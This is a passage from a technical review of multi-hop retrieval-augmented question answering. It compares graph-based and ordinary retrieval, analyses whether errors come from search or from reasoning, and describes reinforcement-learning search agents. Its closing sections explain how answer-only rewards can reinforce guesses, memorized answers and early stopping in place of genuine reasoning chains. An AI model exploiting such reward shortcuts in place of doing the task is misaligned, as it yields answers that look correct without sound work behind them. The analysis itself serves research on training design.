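Zarrinkia and colleagues studied what happens after a graph search succeeds. They used KET-RAG, a 2025 system that saves money by extracting a graph from only part of the text and connecting the rest through shared keywords. For each question, it returns about 10,000 tokens of entity descriptions, relations, summaries and original passages. They drew 500 questions from each benchmark and gave the retrieved material to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

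The correct answer appeared in the retrieved context for 77% to 91% of the questions, but the larger model answered only 35% to 78% correctly. Zarrinkia and colleagues counted an error as a reasoning failure whenever the answer was in the context. By that definition, reasoning failures made up 73% to 84% of the smaller model's errors. The larger model's accuracy scores imply a share of 71% to 77%.

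Their first remedy is a prompt that has the model write the question as a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graph databases. For the Lost Gravity question, a query in their format would be:

```
SELECT ?answer WHERE {
  ?x name "Lost Gravity" .
  ?x manufacturedBy ?maker .
  ?maker locatedIn ?answer .
}
```

In a single call, the model writes this query, looks through the context for a value that fits each line, and then answers. No database runs the query. Writing the query forces the model to name the missing link, `?maker`, before it looks for the country.

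The other remedy trims the context. A program finds the question's entities by matching strings and follows links outward from them for up to three steps. It adds entities that share a passage with those it has reached, then keeps the closest material up to 4,000 tokens. This removes about 60% of the text without calling a model.

| Correct answers (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
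| 8B, plain prompt | 67.0 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| 8B, trimmed context | 63.6 | 30.4 | 19.4 |
| 8B, graph query | 70.6 | 45.6 | 28.8 |
| 8B, both | 76.6 | 55.8 | 30.6 |
| 70B, plain prompt | 78.0 | 48.8 | 35.2 |
| 70B, trimmed context | 79.2 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| 70B, graph query | 80.2 | 61.0 | 43.8 |
| 70B, both | 79.6 | 59.8 | 42.2 |

The SPARQL graph query beat the plain prompt in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 14.2 points. Much of that gain comes from splitting the question, whichever notation is used. When Zarrinkia and colleagues asked for ordinary sub-questions instead, the small model scored 5 to 8 points higher than with SPARQL on every dataset. The large model did better with SPARQL, though by only 0.4 points on HotpotQA.

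With the graph query, trimming raised the small model's score by 6 points on average but lowered the large model's by 1.1 points. With the plain prompt, it lowered the small model's score by 2.9 points. On LightRAG, another graph system, the graph query still helped, but trimming lowered nearly every score. With the large model and the graph query, trimming reduced HotpotQA accuracy from 82.0% to 64.8%.

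The claim that reasoning causes most of the errors needs more care than the remedies do. "Answer present" means only that the answer's text occurs in the context, not that the context contains the facts leading to it. A context that mentions Germany in a list of countries would count as covering the Lost Gravity question, even if it never mentioned Mack Rides. The problem is worse for comparison questions. If someone asks which of two films has the older director, the answer is one of the two titles, and almost any relevant search result contains it. About half of the 2WikiMultihopQA sample consists of comparison questions of some kind.

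In an appendix, Zarrinkia and colleagues apply a stricter test, which requires every entity along the chain to appear in the context:

| Share of errors with the evidence "present" (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, answer text appears | 84 | 80 | 73 |
| 8B, every linking entity appears | 78.8 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| 70B, answer text appears | 77 | 71 | 71 |
| 70B, every linking entity appears | 70.9 | 46.5 | 60.2 |

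The share falls in every case, and most on 2WikiMultihopQA. Even this test can overstate reasoning failure, since two names can both occur in 10,000 tokens without any sentence connecting them. The error count also includes refusals, which were the right response where a linking fact was missing. The small model declined to answer 52% of the MuSiQue questions under the plain prompt, and these refusals made up about two thirds of its errors there.

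Still, the remedies improved answers without retrieving anything new, so some of the original errors must have been composition failures. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the better prompt raised the large model's accuracy by 12.2 points, cutting its errors by about a quarter, which gives a rough idea of how many were composition failures.

### Where graphs beat ordinary RAG

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison. It tested ordinary vector search and several graph systems with the same passage length, encoder and answering models. On Natural Questions, where one passage usually suffices, ordinary RAG scored 64.8 F1 and HippoRAG 2 scored 61.0. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 scored higher, with 63.0 against 60.0 for ordinary RAG. A system that passed only triples to the model scored 25.0 on HotpotQA because extraction had captured only about 66% of the answer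 entities in the graph.

They also tested Microsoft's GraphRAG, which groups the graph's nodes into clusters and has a language model write a report on each. Its local search returns the entities nearest the question, with their relations and the reports on their clusters. These are the results with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles:

| Correct answers (%) | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
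|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, ten passages | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Ordinary RAG, prompt as long as GraphRAG's | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| GraphRAG, graph built by GPT-4o-mini | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |
| GraphRAG, graph built by GPT-4o | 93.6 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 | 75.1 |

GraphRAG scored 5.4 points higher than the standard version of ordinary RAG, but it also put 9,770 retrieved tokens into the prompt, compared with 3,631 for ordinary RAG. When ordinary RAG could use as many tokens, the lead shrank to 0.2 points. GraphRAG still did better on temporal questions, which concern the order of events, while ordinary RAG did better on inference questions. Building the graph with a stronger model added about 4 points overall, but it also made the system worse at declining unanswerable questions. The better graph did not improve the overall score when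 the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered the questions.

The two methods also succeed on different questions. With the smaller Llama, GraphRAG was right and ordinary RAG wrong on 13.6% of the MultiHop-RAG questions, and the reverse was true on 11.6%. Giving the larger model the results of both searches improved on the best single method by 6.4%, but required running both.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, wrote harder questions about old novels and medical guidelines. On fact lookup in the novels, ordinary RAG with reranking and HippoRAG 2 scored about the same, at 60.9% and 60.1%. On questions about the novels that connect several facts, HippoRAG 2 scored 53.4% and ordinary RAG with reranking scored 42.9%. On the equivalent medical questions, HippoRAG 2 led by only 3.3 points.

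On the connected questions about novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the needed evidence, against 64.5% for ordinary RAG, but answered fewer questions correctly (38.5% against 42.9%). Its context was also much less relevant to the question, so the extra evidence was probably mixed with distracting text. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) likewise found that retrieving more did not improve answers in proportion.

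Larger reported leads for graphs deserve suspicion. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that graphs beat single-shot vector search by about 27 points on multi-step questions. But the vector search covered all of Wikipedia, while the graphs covered only the paragraphs supplied with the benchmark questions, which made their search far easier.

When a language model judges a comparison, its choice can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more comprehensive of two summaries, GraphRAG's local search won 97% of the time with the summaries in one order and 12% with the order reversed. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) corrected for biases of this kind and found much smaller gains for three graph systems than earlier reports had.

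### What the graph costs

Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to index MultiHop-RAG for ordinary RAG, 5,560 seconds for Microsoft's GraphRAG and 7,702 for a plain graph of triples. Once its index was built, GraphRAG ran searches slightly faster than ordinary RAG, so the indexing time matters less when people ask many questions about documents that rarely change. HippoRAG is easier to update because it can add new links to its graph, whereas systems that depend on summaries have to rewrite them.

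Fan and colleagues measured the cost of building a graph with GPT-4o-mini, per million tokens of text. HippoRAG 2 cost $2.85 and took 1.19 hours, and Microsoft's GraphRAG cost $13.19 and took 1.72 hours. At those rates, building a graph from the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues searched, roughly 2.8 billion tokens, would cost about $8,000 with HippoRAG 2 and $37,000 with GraphRAG. LinearRAG had no model-call costs because it links entities without having a language model extract relations.

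Cheaper graphs can still be worth building. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, designed EffiRAG, which uses the graph only to locate passages and then gives the model the original text. They tested it on 120 questions that require comparing or combining documents, with a language model judging each pair of answers in both orders. EffiRAG beat ordinary vector search on 58 questions and lost on 15, and neither was consistently preferred on the other 47. Indexing and answering cost 41 cents in all, against 14 cents for ordinary search. A version that built its graph from noun phrases, without a language model, cost 23 cents, but it lost to the full system on 44 questions and beat it on 26.

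## Do systems fail more often at finding evidence or at combining it?

Published error counts conflict. Zarrinkia and colleagues attributed most of a graph system's errors to reasoning, while about half of PyRAG's errors came from searches that missed the evidence. Sorting errors by cause is also a weak method, because a wrong answer often has more than one cause. A stronger test gives the model every gold passage, which rules out search failures, and counts the questions it still gets wrong. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 11 models and compared the results with those of a system that had to find the evidence itself.

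### Eleven models on chemistry questions

*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,186 chemistry questions that take one to four hops. A language model first extracted relations between substances from the introductions of chemistry preprints. A program then picked paths through the resulting graph, taking each link from a different text. Finally, language models wrote a question for each link and merged the questions on a path into one. Every answer is short, usually a name.

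Models are less able to answer specialised questions from memory. Without documents, the models that Khodadad and colleagues tested averaged 49% on HotpotQA's chemistry questions but 34% on the new, specialised ones.

Astaraki and colleagues tested each model in three conditions. In the first, the model answered from memory, without documents. In the second, it received gold passages containing the evidence for every hop at once, with no distractors. These passages average 188 tokens, so even a four-hop question came with only about 750 tokens of text. In the third, iterative search, the model could search up to five times. A language model graded the answers, accepting synonyms and chemical formulas.

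Mean accuracy across 11 models was 37.16% with no documents, 69.14% with gold passages and 80.89% with iterative search. If the models failed only at finding evidence, the gold passages should have brought accuracy close to 100%, but the models still missed 31% of the questions on average. More surprisingly, all 11 did better with iterative search than with the gold passages.

### The controller and the failures in its logs

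A program called the controller alternates searches with calls to the model. It first searches with the question itself and puts ten passages into the prompt. The model writes a partial answer of what it has established so far, then either writes a query for the next hop or stops. When it stops, it must answer from the passages and cite them. For the Lost Gravity question, the model would name Mack Rides as the builder in its first partial answer, then write a query to find where the company is based.

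After each search, the controller keeps the ten new passages and at most two from each earlier search, so the prompt never holds more than 18. The partial answers and old queries stay in the prompt.

The benchmark records the correct path through each question, so Astaraki and colleagues had a language model compare the logs with that path and label what went wrong. This table shows accuracy in runs with and without five of the failures:

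| Failure | What happened | With it (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | No search returned anything about one of the hops | 49.2 | 77.9 |
| Distractor latch | The searches fixed on a similar but wrong substance | 30.9 | 84.8 |
| Early stop | The model answered before it had enough evidence | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Vague query | A query named no concrete target | 66.0 | 77.5 |
| Fused query | One query tried to cover several hops | 72.3 | 78.3 |

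Coverage gaps occurred in about 16% of runs. Distractor latches affected from 11.1% of questions (GPT-5) to 24.2% (Mistral Large). In one example, the question described one class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal) and asked which other class affects catalysts alongside it. The first search returned a sentence naming both classes. Later searches kept returning text about phosphines, which belong to the class the question had described, and the model answered "phosphines."

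The gaps in the table probably overstate how much each failure lowers accuracy, since a hard question can cause both a bad search and a bad answer.

Models also tended to drop names between searches. GPT-4o's second query contained none of the key names from its partial answer 47.2% of the time. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as models abandoning a weak first guess. It could also be the problem Zhu and colleagues found in question splitting, where the second query leaves out the bridge entity.

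Astaraki and colleagues label a wrong answer a composition failure if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the search results. This was the most common label, covering 87.3% of wrong answers. The figure fell to 58.6% when they counted only runs in which the searches had covered every hop.

Even 58.6% may be too high. The controller drops most of the passages from earlier searches, so some of the evidence may have left the prompt before the model answered. Some of the answers marked wrong are also debatable. For a question about the field that studies a uranium compound, the expected answer was "uranium chemistry", and the model lost the point for "actinide chemistry", the broader field that includes uranium. Chemists who reviewed 120 of the benchmark's questions for Khodadad and colleagues rated 12 poor, mostly because those questions had several valid answers.

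### Most of the gain came from written reasoning

The comparison between gold passages and iterative search is confounded because iterative search gave the model a chance to write out its reasoning as well as new passages. With gold passages, GPT-4o answered in about 10 tokens. With iterative search, it wrote about 449, including a partial answer before each new query.

To separate the two, Astaraki and colleagues gave three of the models the gold passages again and told them to reason step by step before answering. The last two columns below split the total gain from iterative search into the gain from written reasoning with the same evidence and the remainder.

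| Correct answers (%) | Gold passages | Gold passages with written reasoning | Iterative search | Gain from reasoning (points) | Remaining gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.32 | 78.08 | 81.96 | 21.76 | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.13 | 81.45 | 84.49 | 13.32 | 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73.27 | 83.22 | 86.09 | 9.95 | 2.87 |

Written reasoning accounts for 85% of GPT-4o's gain and for 81% and 78% of the gains in the two Claude settings. The extended-thinking setting already reasons before answering, but the instruction still raised its accuracy by 10 points and roughly tripled its output.

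The remaining gain is about 34 to 46 questions per model. It appeared in all three cases, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the paper's title suggests. Astaraki and colleagues attribute it to the model taking in a little evidence at a time and then searching for what it needs next. Their further claim that this spares the model from handling too much text at once is doubtful, because the loop's prompt held 10 to 18 passages, while the gold condition had one to four and no distractors. Their own check also found that the questions only the loop got right were not concentrated among those with the longest gold passages.

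Extra computation could explain some of the rest, since Claude with extended thinking wrote twice as many tokens in the loop as it did when reasoning over the gold passages. But it can't explain all of it, because standard Claude scored higher in the loop while writing fewer tokens (715 against 910).

The searches may also have found useful facts that the gold passages lack. When a question was too vague, Khodadad and colleagues had a language model add details from other sources. If the gold passages don't contain those details, they are not sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and a search could find what is missing. Giving the model the gold passages one hop at a time, with no search, would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the order alone.

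The ablation covers only three of the 11 models, and the result might differ for the others. Mistral Large scored 2.70 points higher with iterative search than with gold passages. If written reasoning had helped it even a third as much as it helped Claude with extended thinking, it would have scored higher with the gold passages.

### Questions that iteration lost

Mistral Large scored only 2.70 points higher with iterative search than with the gold passages. It answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only with iterative search, so at least 11% of all questions, about 130, must be ones it answered correctly with the gold passages but incorrectly with iterative search.

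Searching can also override correct knowledge. On average, models answered 6.7% of the questions they had gotten right from memory incorrectly after searching. The rate was 14.1% for Mistral Large and 11.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 2.7% for standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses that the models would also have gotten wrong on a second attempt from memory. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow the text in their prompt may rely on a misleading passage instead of their own knowledge.

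All 11 models failed on the same 356 questions with no documents, 73 with gold passages and only 21 with iterative search. Thirteen of those 21 have four hops. Some of these four-hop questions may be faulty, because the chemists found that questions with more hops were more often of low quality.

### Why the error counts disagree

The three error counts come from very different tests:

| | PyRAG | KET-RAG | Chemistry study |
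|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue | Chemistry, one to four hops |
| Collection searched | All of Wikipedia | Paragraphs pooled from 500 questions per benchmark | Chemistry texts |
| Text in the prompt | 5 passages per search, 10 on a retry | About 10,000 tokens | 10 to 18 passages |
| Model | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 11 large models |
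| When a failed search gets the blame | The search missed the gold evidence | The answer's text is absent from the prompt | The correct answer is absent from all search results |
| Errors blamed on search | About half | 16% to 27% | 13% |

The size of the collection probably matters most. Shi and colleagues ran PyRAG on the 2018 Wikipedia, which Karpukhin and colleagues had split into 21 million passages. Zarrinkia and colleagues built their collection from the paragraphs supplied with the benchmark questions, at most 5,000 for HotpotQA and 10,000 for MuSiQue. The Mack Rides article is much easier to find among 5,000 paragraphs than among 21 million. KET-RAG also puts far more text into the prompt, so the answer is more likely to be there but harder to pick out.

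The share of errors made when the answer is in the retrieved text depends on the model and the prompt, even when the search stays the same. Zarrinkia and colleagues found that this share was 9 to 11 points lower on every benchmark with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the graph-query prompt than with the smaller Llama and a plain prompt, given the same retrieved text. The better model and prompt must have removed errors in reading and reasoning, so failed searches made up more of the remaining errors.

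The figures also depend on how each study defines an error. KET-RAG's share of reasoning failures fell under the stricter test, which required every linking entity to be in the prompt. Shi and colleagues looked for the gold evidence, which is also stricter than matching the answer's text. They list refusals separately, while Zarrinkia and colleagues count a refusal as a reasoning failure if the answer was in the prompt.

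Each situation's share of errors also depends on how often it arises. In the chemistry results, about 16 of every 100 questions that a model can't answer from memory have a coverage gap, and the model misses about 8 of those. It also misses about 19 of the 84 questions without a gap. So 70% of the errors happen when the search has covered every hop, even though a gap more than doubles the risk of a wrong answer. If the collection were much larger and half the questions had a gap, a model with the same accuracy in each situation would miss about 25 questions with a gap and 11 without. The share of errors with complete coverage would fall to 30%, though the model would be no better at combining facts.

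Improving a system's search also raises the share of its failures caused by reasoning. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) compares A-RAG with ExecutionRAG, which keeps a register of its progress to guide the search. On two-hop questions, missing evidence caused 57.5% of A-RAG's failures and 40.2% of ExecutionRAG's, while the share caused by reasoning rose from 12.5% to 25.2%. This doesn't necessarily mean ExecutionRAG reasons worse, because fixing some of the search failures makes every other cause a larger share of those that remain.

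Missing evidence causes a larger share of failures as questions require more steps. For A-RAG, it rose from 57.5% of failures at two hops to 75.0% at four, while reasoning errors fell to 0.8%. A system that lacks one of four necessary facts fails regardless of how well it can combine them.

Changing one part of a system and measuring how many answers improve is more informative. Zarrinkia and colleagues chose a prompt to suit each type of question, trimmed the retrieved text and tried a second prompt if the model declined to answer. With no new search, the small Llama's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 31.4% to 64.8%. These changes therefore corrected its errors on at least 33% of the questions, either by helping it use evidence it already had or by drawing out guesses and memorized answers. The written-reasoning ablation is the same kind of test, and it corrected half of the errors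 GPT-4o made with gold passages.

### FRAMES and the limits of a perfect search

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna et al., 2024) introduces FRAMES, a set of 824 questions designed to test search and reasoning together. Each question requires between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles, and many require further steps after the facts have been found. One question is to give, in Roman numerals, the year five years after the founding of the largest country in North America.

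Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, correctly answered 40.8% of the questions from memory and 47.4% when given the four articles that BM25 ranked highest for each question. Those four included only about 15% of the articles it needed. With every needed article in the prompt, it reached 72.9%. Perfect retrieval fixed a little over half of the errors the model made from memory. About 80% of the remaining errors were on questions that involved arithmetic, tables or a final conversion, such as to Roman numerals.

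Krishna and colleagues then let the model search in five rounds, with five queries in each. Their first version reached only about 52% accuracy because the model repeated similar queries and didn't recover from a wrong turn. They added examples of good query sequences, told it not to repeat itself and to think step by step, and returned ten articles per query instead of two. Accuracy rose to 66%, closing 25 points of the 32-point gap between answering from memory and answering with perfect retrieval.

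On numerical questions, the searching system did better than the model given all the gold articles. Astaraki and colleagues found the same pattern in chemistry, and the explanation may be the same, since only the searching system was told to think step by step.

The 72.9% that Krishna and colleagues describe as an upper bound applies only to one 2024 model with one prompt. By February 2026, Wizwand's *Multi-hop Factual Reasoning on FRAMES* listed three systems that beat it while doing their own searches: ROMA at 82.3%, Kimi-Researcher at 78.8% and Open Deep Search at 75.3%. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed Kimi K2-Thinking at 87.0%. Much of what looked in 2024 like a limit on reasoning over perfect evidence has therefore disappeared.

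### What limits which kind of system

A small model that searches a small collection is limited mainly by how well it uses what it finds. The KET-RAG experiments are the clearest example. Using a larger model, or letting the model write out its reasoning, should help such a system more than improving the retriever.

A system that searches a very large collection and reads only a few passages fails more often at finding evidence than at combining it. PyRAG is one example, and longer reasoning chains make the problem worse. Writing out the reasoning can still improve the system's queries, but it can't replace a fact that no search returns.

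A strong model that is given the gold passages and allowed to reason has little to gain on the chemistry questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 12.3% of them in the loop. Since the chemists rated 10% of the questions they sampled as poor, faulty questions could account for a good part of those errors.

Separately, noise still lowers the accuracy of the best models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that six flagship models scored between 82.9% and 89.4% with clean evidence, and between 67.5% and 80.5% with the same kind of evidence buried in noise. Burying the evidence roughly doubled the error rate of Anthropic's Fable 5, from 10.6% to 22.1%, but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only from 17.1% to 21.1%. Models with similar scores on buried evidence can therefore differ in whether noise is their larger problem.

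On the open web, finding the right source seems to be the harder part for recent models. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which models searching online were generally accurate on well-formed English questions, and most of their errors came from retrieval. Three language models classified the errors by majority vote. One category covers cases where a model found a relevant source whose details differed from the source the question was based on. A model can reason correctly from such a source and still get the answer wrong.

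## Do models trained to search reason over several steps or find shortcuts?

The systems in the earlier sections mostly rely on a prompt to guide their searches. A search agent instead learns from practice when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Its developers give it a search engine and questions with known answers, then adjust its parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. Whether it learns to link facts depends on how its developers define success and whether there is an easier way to answer the questions.

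### How Search-R1 learns from final answers

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The instructions tell the model to reason each time it receives new information, and to write a query between two markers if it still lacks a fact. When the model closes the query, a program runs the search, inserts the three best passages and lets the model continue. The run ends when the model gives an answer or uses up its allowed number of actions.

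Teaching this by imitation would take many recorded examples of good searches, which are hard to collect. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. The score, or reward, for a run $y$ on question $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=\mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}},a_{\text{gold}})$$

which is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

Training repeats a cycle of attempting questions, scoring the runs and updating the model. The main method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network that predicts how well a run will end. The advantage $A_t$ of token $t$ is roughly how much better the run went from that point than the second network predicted. The update maximizes the average over runs of

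$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the updated model's probability for token $y_t$ to the old model's. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping removes any benefit from changing a probability too far in one update.

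The indicator $I(y_t)$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the search engine. Without this mask, the update would treat retrieved Wikipedia text as the model's own output. Removing the mask lowered the 7B model's average score over seven question sets from 43.1% to 34.3%, and its MuSiQue score from 19.6% to 10.8%.

Jin and colleagues trained models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those datasets and on others not used in training. The table shows part of the results. In the row for training without search, the model was trained with the same kind of reward but had no search engine.

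| Exact match (%) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain RAG | 34.9 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| 7B, trained without search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |
| 3B, plain RAG | 34.8 | 25.5 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 3B, Search-R1 | 40.6 | 28.4 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 |

With the larger model, Search-R1 scored more than three times as high as plain RAG on MuSiQue, although none of its training questions came from that dataset. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about searching. It also searched more often as training went on.

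### Why a right answer can reward a bad chain

The reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose the model finds the Lost Gravity article, never looks up Mack Rides, and answers "Germany" because many roller coasters come from there. It gets a reward of 1, the same as a run that found both facts. A run that finds both articles but answers "Mack Rides" gets 0, the same as a run that never searched and answered incorrectly. These rewards follow from the formula, which doesn't show how often such runs occur.

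Over many questions, sound chains should earn more reward than guesses, but early in training they may not. If a model completes a two-hop chain 4% of the time and guesses correctly 8% of the time (invented figures), the updates will mostly strengthen guessing, and the model will get little practice at chains. The 3B results fit this pattern, as training improved that model's score on Natural Questions by 5.8 points but its MuSiQue score by only 0.2. A 3B version that started from an instruction-tuned model did better, scoring 10.3% on MuSiQue, so the starting point matters too.

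The model trained with the same kind of reward but without search averaged 27.6% over the seven question sets, compared with 18.1% for an untrained 7B model and 43.1% for Search-R1. Training without search therefore achieved more than a third of Search-R1's gain over the untrained model. Because this model never read a document, it can only have become better at recalling facts, guessing, or giving its answer in the expected form.

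### Paying for each search

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *StepSearch* by rewarding each search as well as the final answer. They started with MuSiQue, which includes sub-questions and gold passages, and had GPT-4o write reference queries for each sub-question. They kept only queries that returned valid results from at least half of the search engines they tried.

The reward for search number $t$ is

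$$r_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(b_{i,t}-b_{i,t-1}\right)-\frac{u_t}{k}$$

The first part measures new information. For each of the $n$ gold passages, $b_{i,t}$ is the similarity between gold passage $i$ and the closest match that the first $t$ searches have found, starting from 0 before any search. The second part is a penalty, in which $u_t$ is the number of the $k$ returned passages that earlier searches had already found.

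Suppose the first search on the Lost Gravity question returns the coaster's article, which matches one gold passage perfectly and has a similarity of 0.2 to the other. The reward is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. A second search that finds the Mack Rides article raises the other similarity from 0.2 to 1, so its reward is 0.4 if all three of its passages are new and about 0.07 if one is a repeat. Repeating the first search exactly gives a reward of −1. A run that finds both articles but answers wrongly still gets credit for its searches, which it wouldn't under the Search-R1 reward.

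Wang and colleagues compared this with the same training method rewarded only for the final answer:

| Exact match (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, final answer only | 22.3 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| 3B, StepSearch | 32.9 | 33.9 | 18.1 | 32.8 |
| 7B, final answer only | 37.4 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 43.2 |
| 7B, StepSearch | 38.0 | 38.5 | 21.6 | 46.7 |

The small model's score on MuSiQue doubled, while the larger model's rose by only 1.8 points. This fits the idea that a reward for final answers fails mainly when a model is too weak to find successful chains by chance. Most of the benefit came from the information-gain part. Adding it alone raised the 3B model's MuSiQue score from 9.0% to 16.9%, whereas adding the penalty alone lowered it to 8.3%.

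The choice of training questions may matter about as much as the reward. StepSearch was trained on 19,000 MuSiQue questions and Search-R1 on about 170,000 from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and each does best on the kind of questions it was trained on. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a 7B version of Search-R1 scored 43.2% on HotpotQA, against 38.0% for StepSearch. ReSearch was also trained on MuSiQue, with a reward only for the answer and its format. Wang and colleagues measured it at 18.4% on MuSiQue, but Shi and colleagues list it at 22.3%, compared with 22.6% for StepSearch.

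A step reward also doesn't check the whole chain of reasoning. It measures whether a search returned text that resembles the gold passages, and the model may then ignore that text. It undervalues useful searches that return different text. For example, an agent could learn where Mack Rides is from a list of German companies, but the list might look little like the gold passage. Step rewards also require gold passages for every training question, which few collections outside benchmarks have.

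### Training the reader with distractors

In *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026; not the Huang and colleagues who studied gaps between gold documents) trained the model that reads the passages instead of the one that searches. Their system, RAG-RL, is based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Each prompt contains all the gold passages plus some distractors, and the model must reason, answer and cite the passages it used. It earns 5 points for an exact answer, up to 5 for citing the gold passages and a smaller reward for correct formatting, and loses 2 for each wrong citation. A correct guess without the right citations therefore earns less than a correct answer that cites the gold passages.

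They varied the number of distractors during training and tested on MuSiQue, once with up to 18 distractors and once with gold passages only:

| Answer F1 on MuSiQue | With distractors | Gold passages only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9 | 41.2 |
| Always the maximum number of distractors | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Number of distractors grows steadily | 44.7 | 61.1 |
| Half the questions with the fewest, then half with the most | 47.2 | 65.1 |
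| The same halves, rewarded for format only | 41.3 | 58.0 |

Easy examples helped, and jumping straight from the easiest to the hardest mostly beat increasing the difficulty gradually. The order of the examples hardly mattered. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the gradually harder set, F1 was 44.3 instead of 44.7. Based on figures they tracked during training, they suggested that prompts with few distractors teach the model to cite correctly, a skill it can then apply to longer prompts.

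In the last row, a model rewarded only for formatting its output correctly gained 15.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the full reward. The untrained model could evidently answer many more of these questions than its first attempts suggested, since its F1 rose from 25.4 with one attempt per question to 43.4 with 32. Much of the training seems to have made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer.

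Training made the model a better reader in general but did not make it less sensitive to noise. Distractors lowered its F1 by 15.3 points before training and 17.9 afterwards. Because every prompt contains all the evidence, the model also never learned what to do when a hop is missing. Huang and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest training models to reply that a question is unanswerable.

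### Three ways around the chain

A model can score well on multi-step questions without linking any facts if it learned the answer in training. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Qwen on questions about films and sport that other researchers had written in March 2024, without giving the models any documents. Accuracy on the film questions was 24.4% for a model trained on text up to June 2023, 34.3% for one with an October 2023 cutoff, and 43.9% for one with a mid-2024 cutoff. Accuracy on fast-changing sports facts rose from 3.8% to 27.4%. Asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two*.

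Lin and colleagues argue that better general ability can't explain such jumps, because the models' ratings on a public leaderboard rose by only 6.7%. That comparison is weak because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage increase means little. The results on fast-changing facts are much more persuasive, because a model can't work out who won a contest last month by reasoning alone.

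The wording of a question can also help a model find the answer. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hint. The first gives the reasoning steps, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", so the model only has to follow them. The second describes the answer, in this case a radio presenter and former footballer, at least 20 years older than his wife, who was a Labor candidate in 2007. A model can then collect possible answers and check them against the description. Without either hint, the question is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" By this standard, the Lost Gravity question gives away little. It would give away the steps if it asked for the country of the company that built the ride.

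Some multi-step questions can be answered from one passage. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a HotpotQA question that asks for the White House Chief of Staff, born in 1950, who took the job when Elaine Duke became Secretary of Homeland Security. The model planned three searches. The first returned Duke's article, which names John F. Kelly as the new Chief of Staff, and the model answered correctly without checking his year of birth. If a training set contains many questions like this, rewarding correct answers teaches the model to stop after one search.

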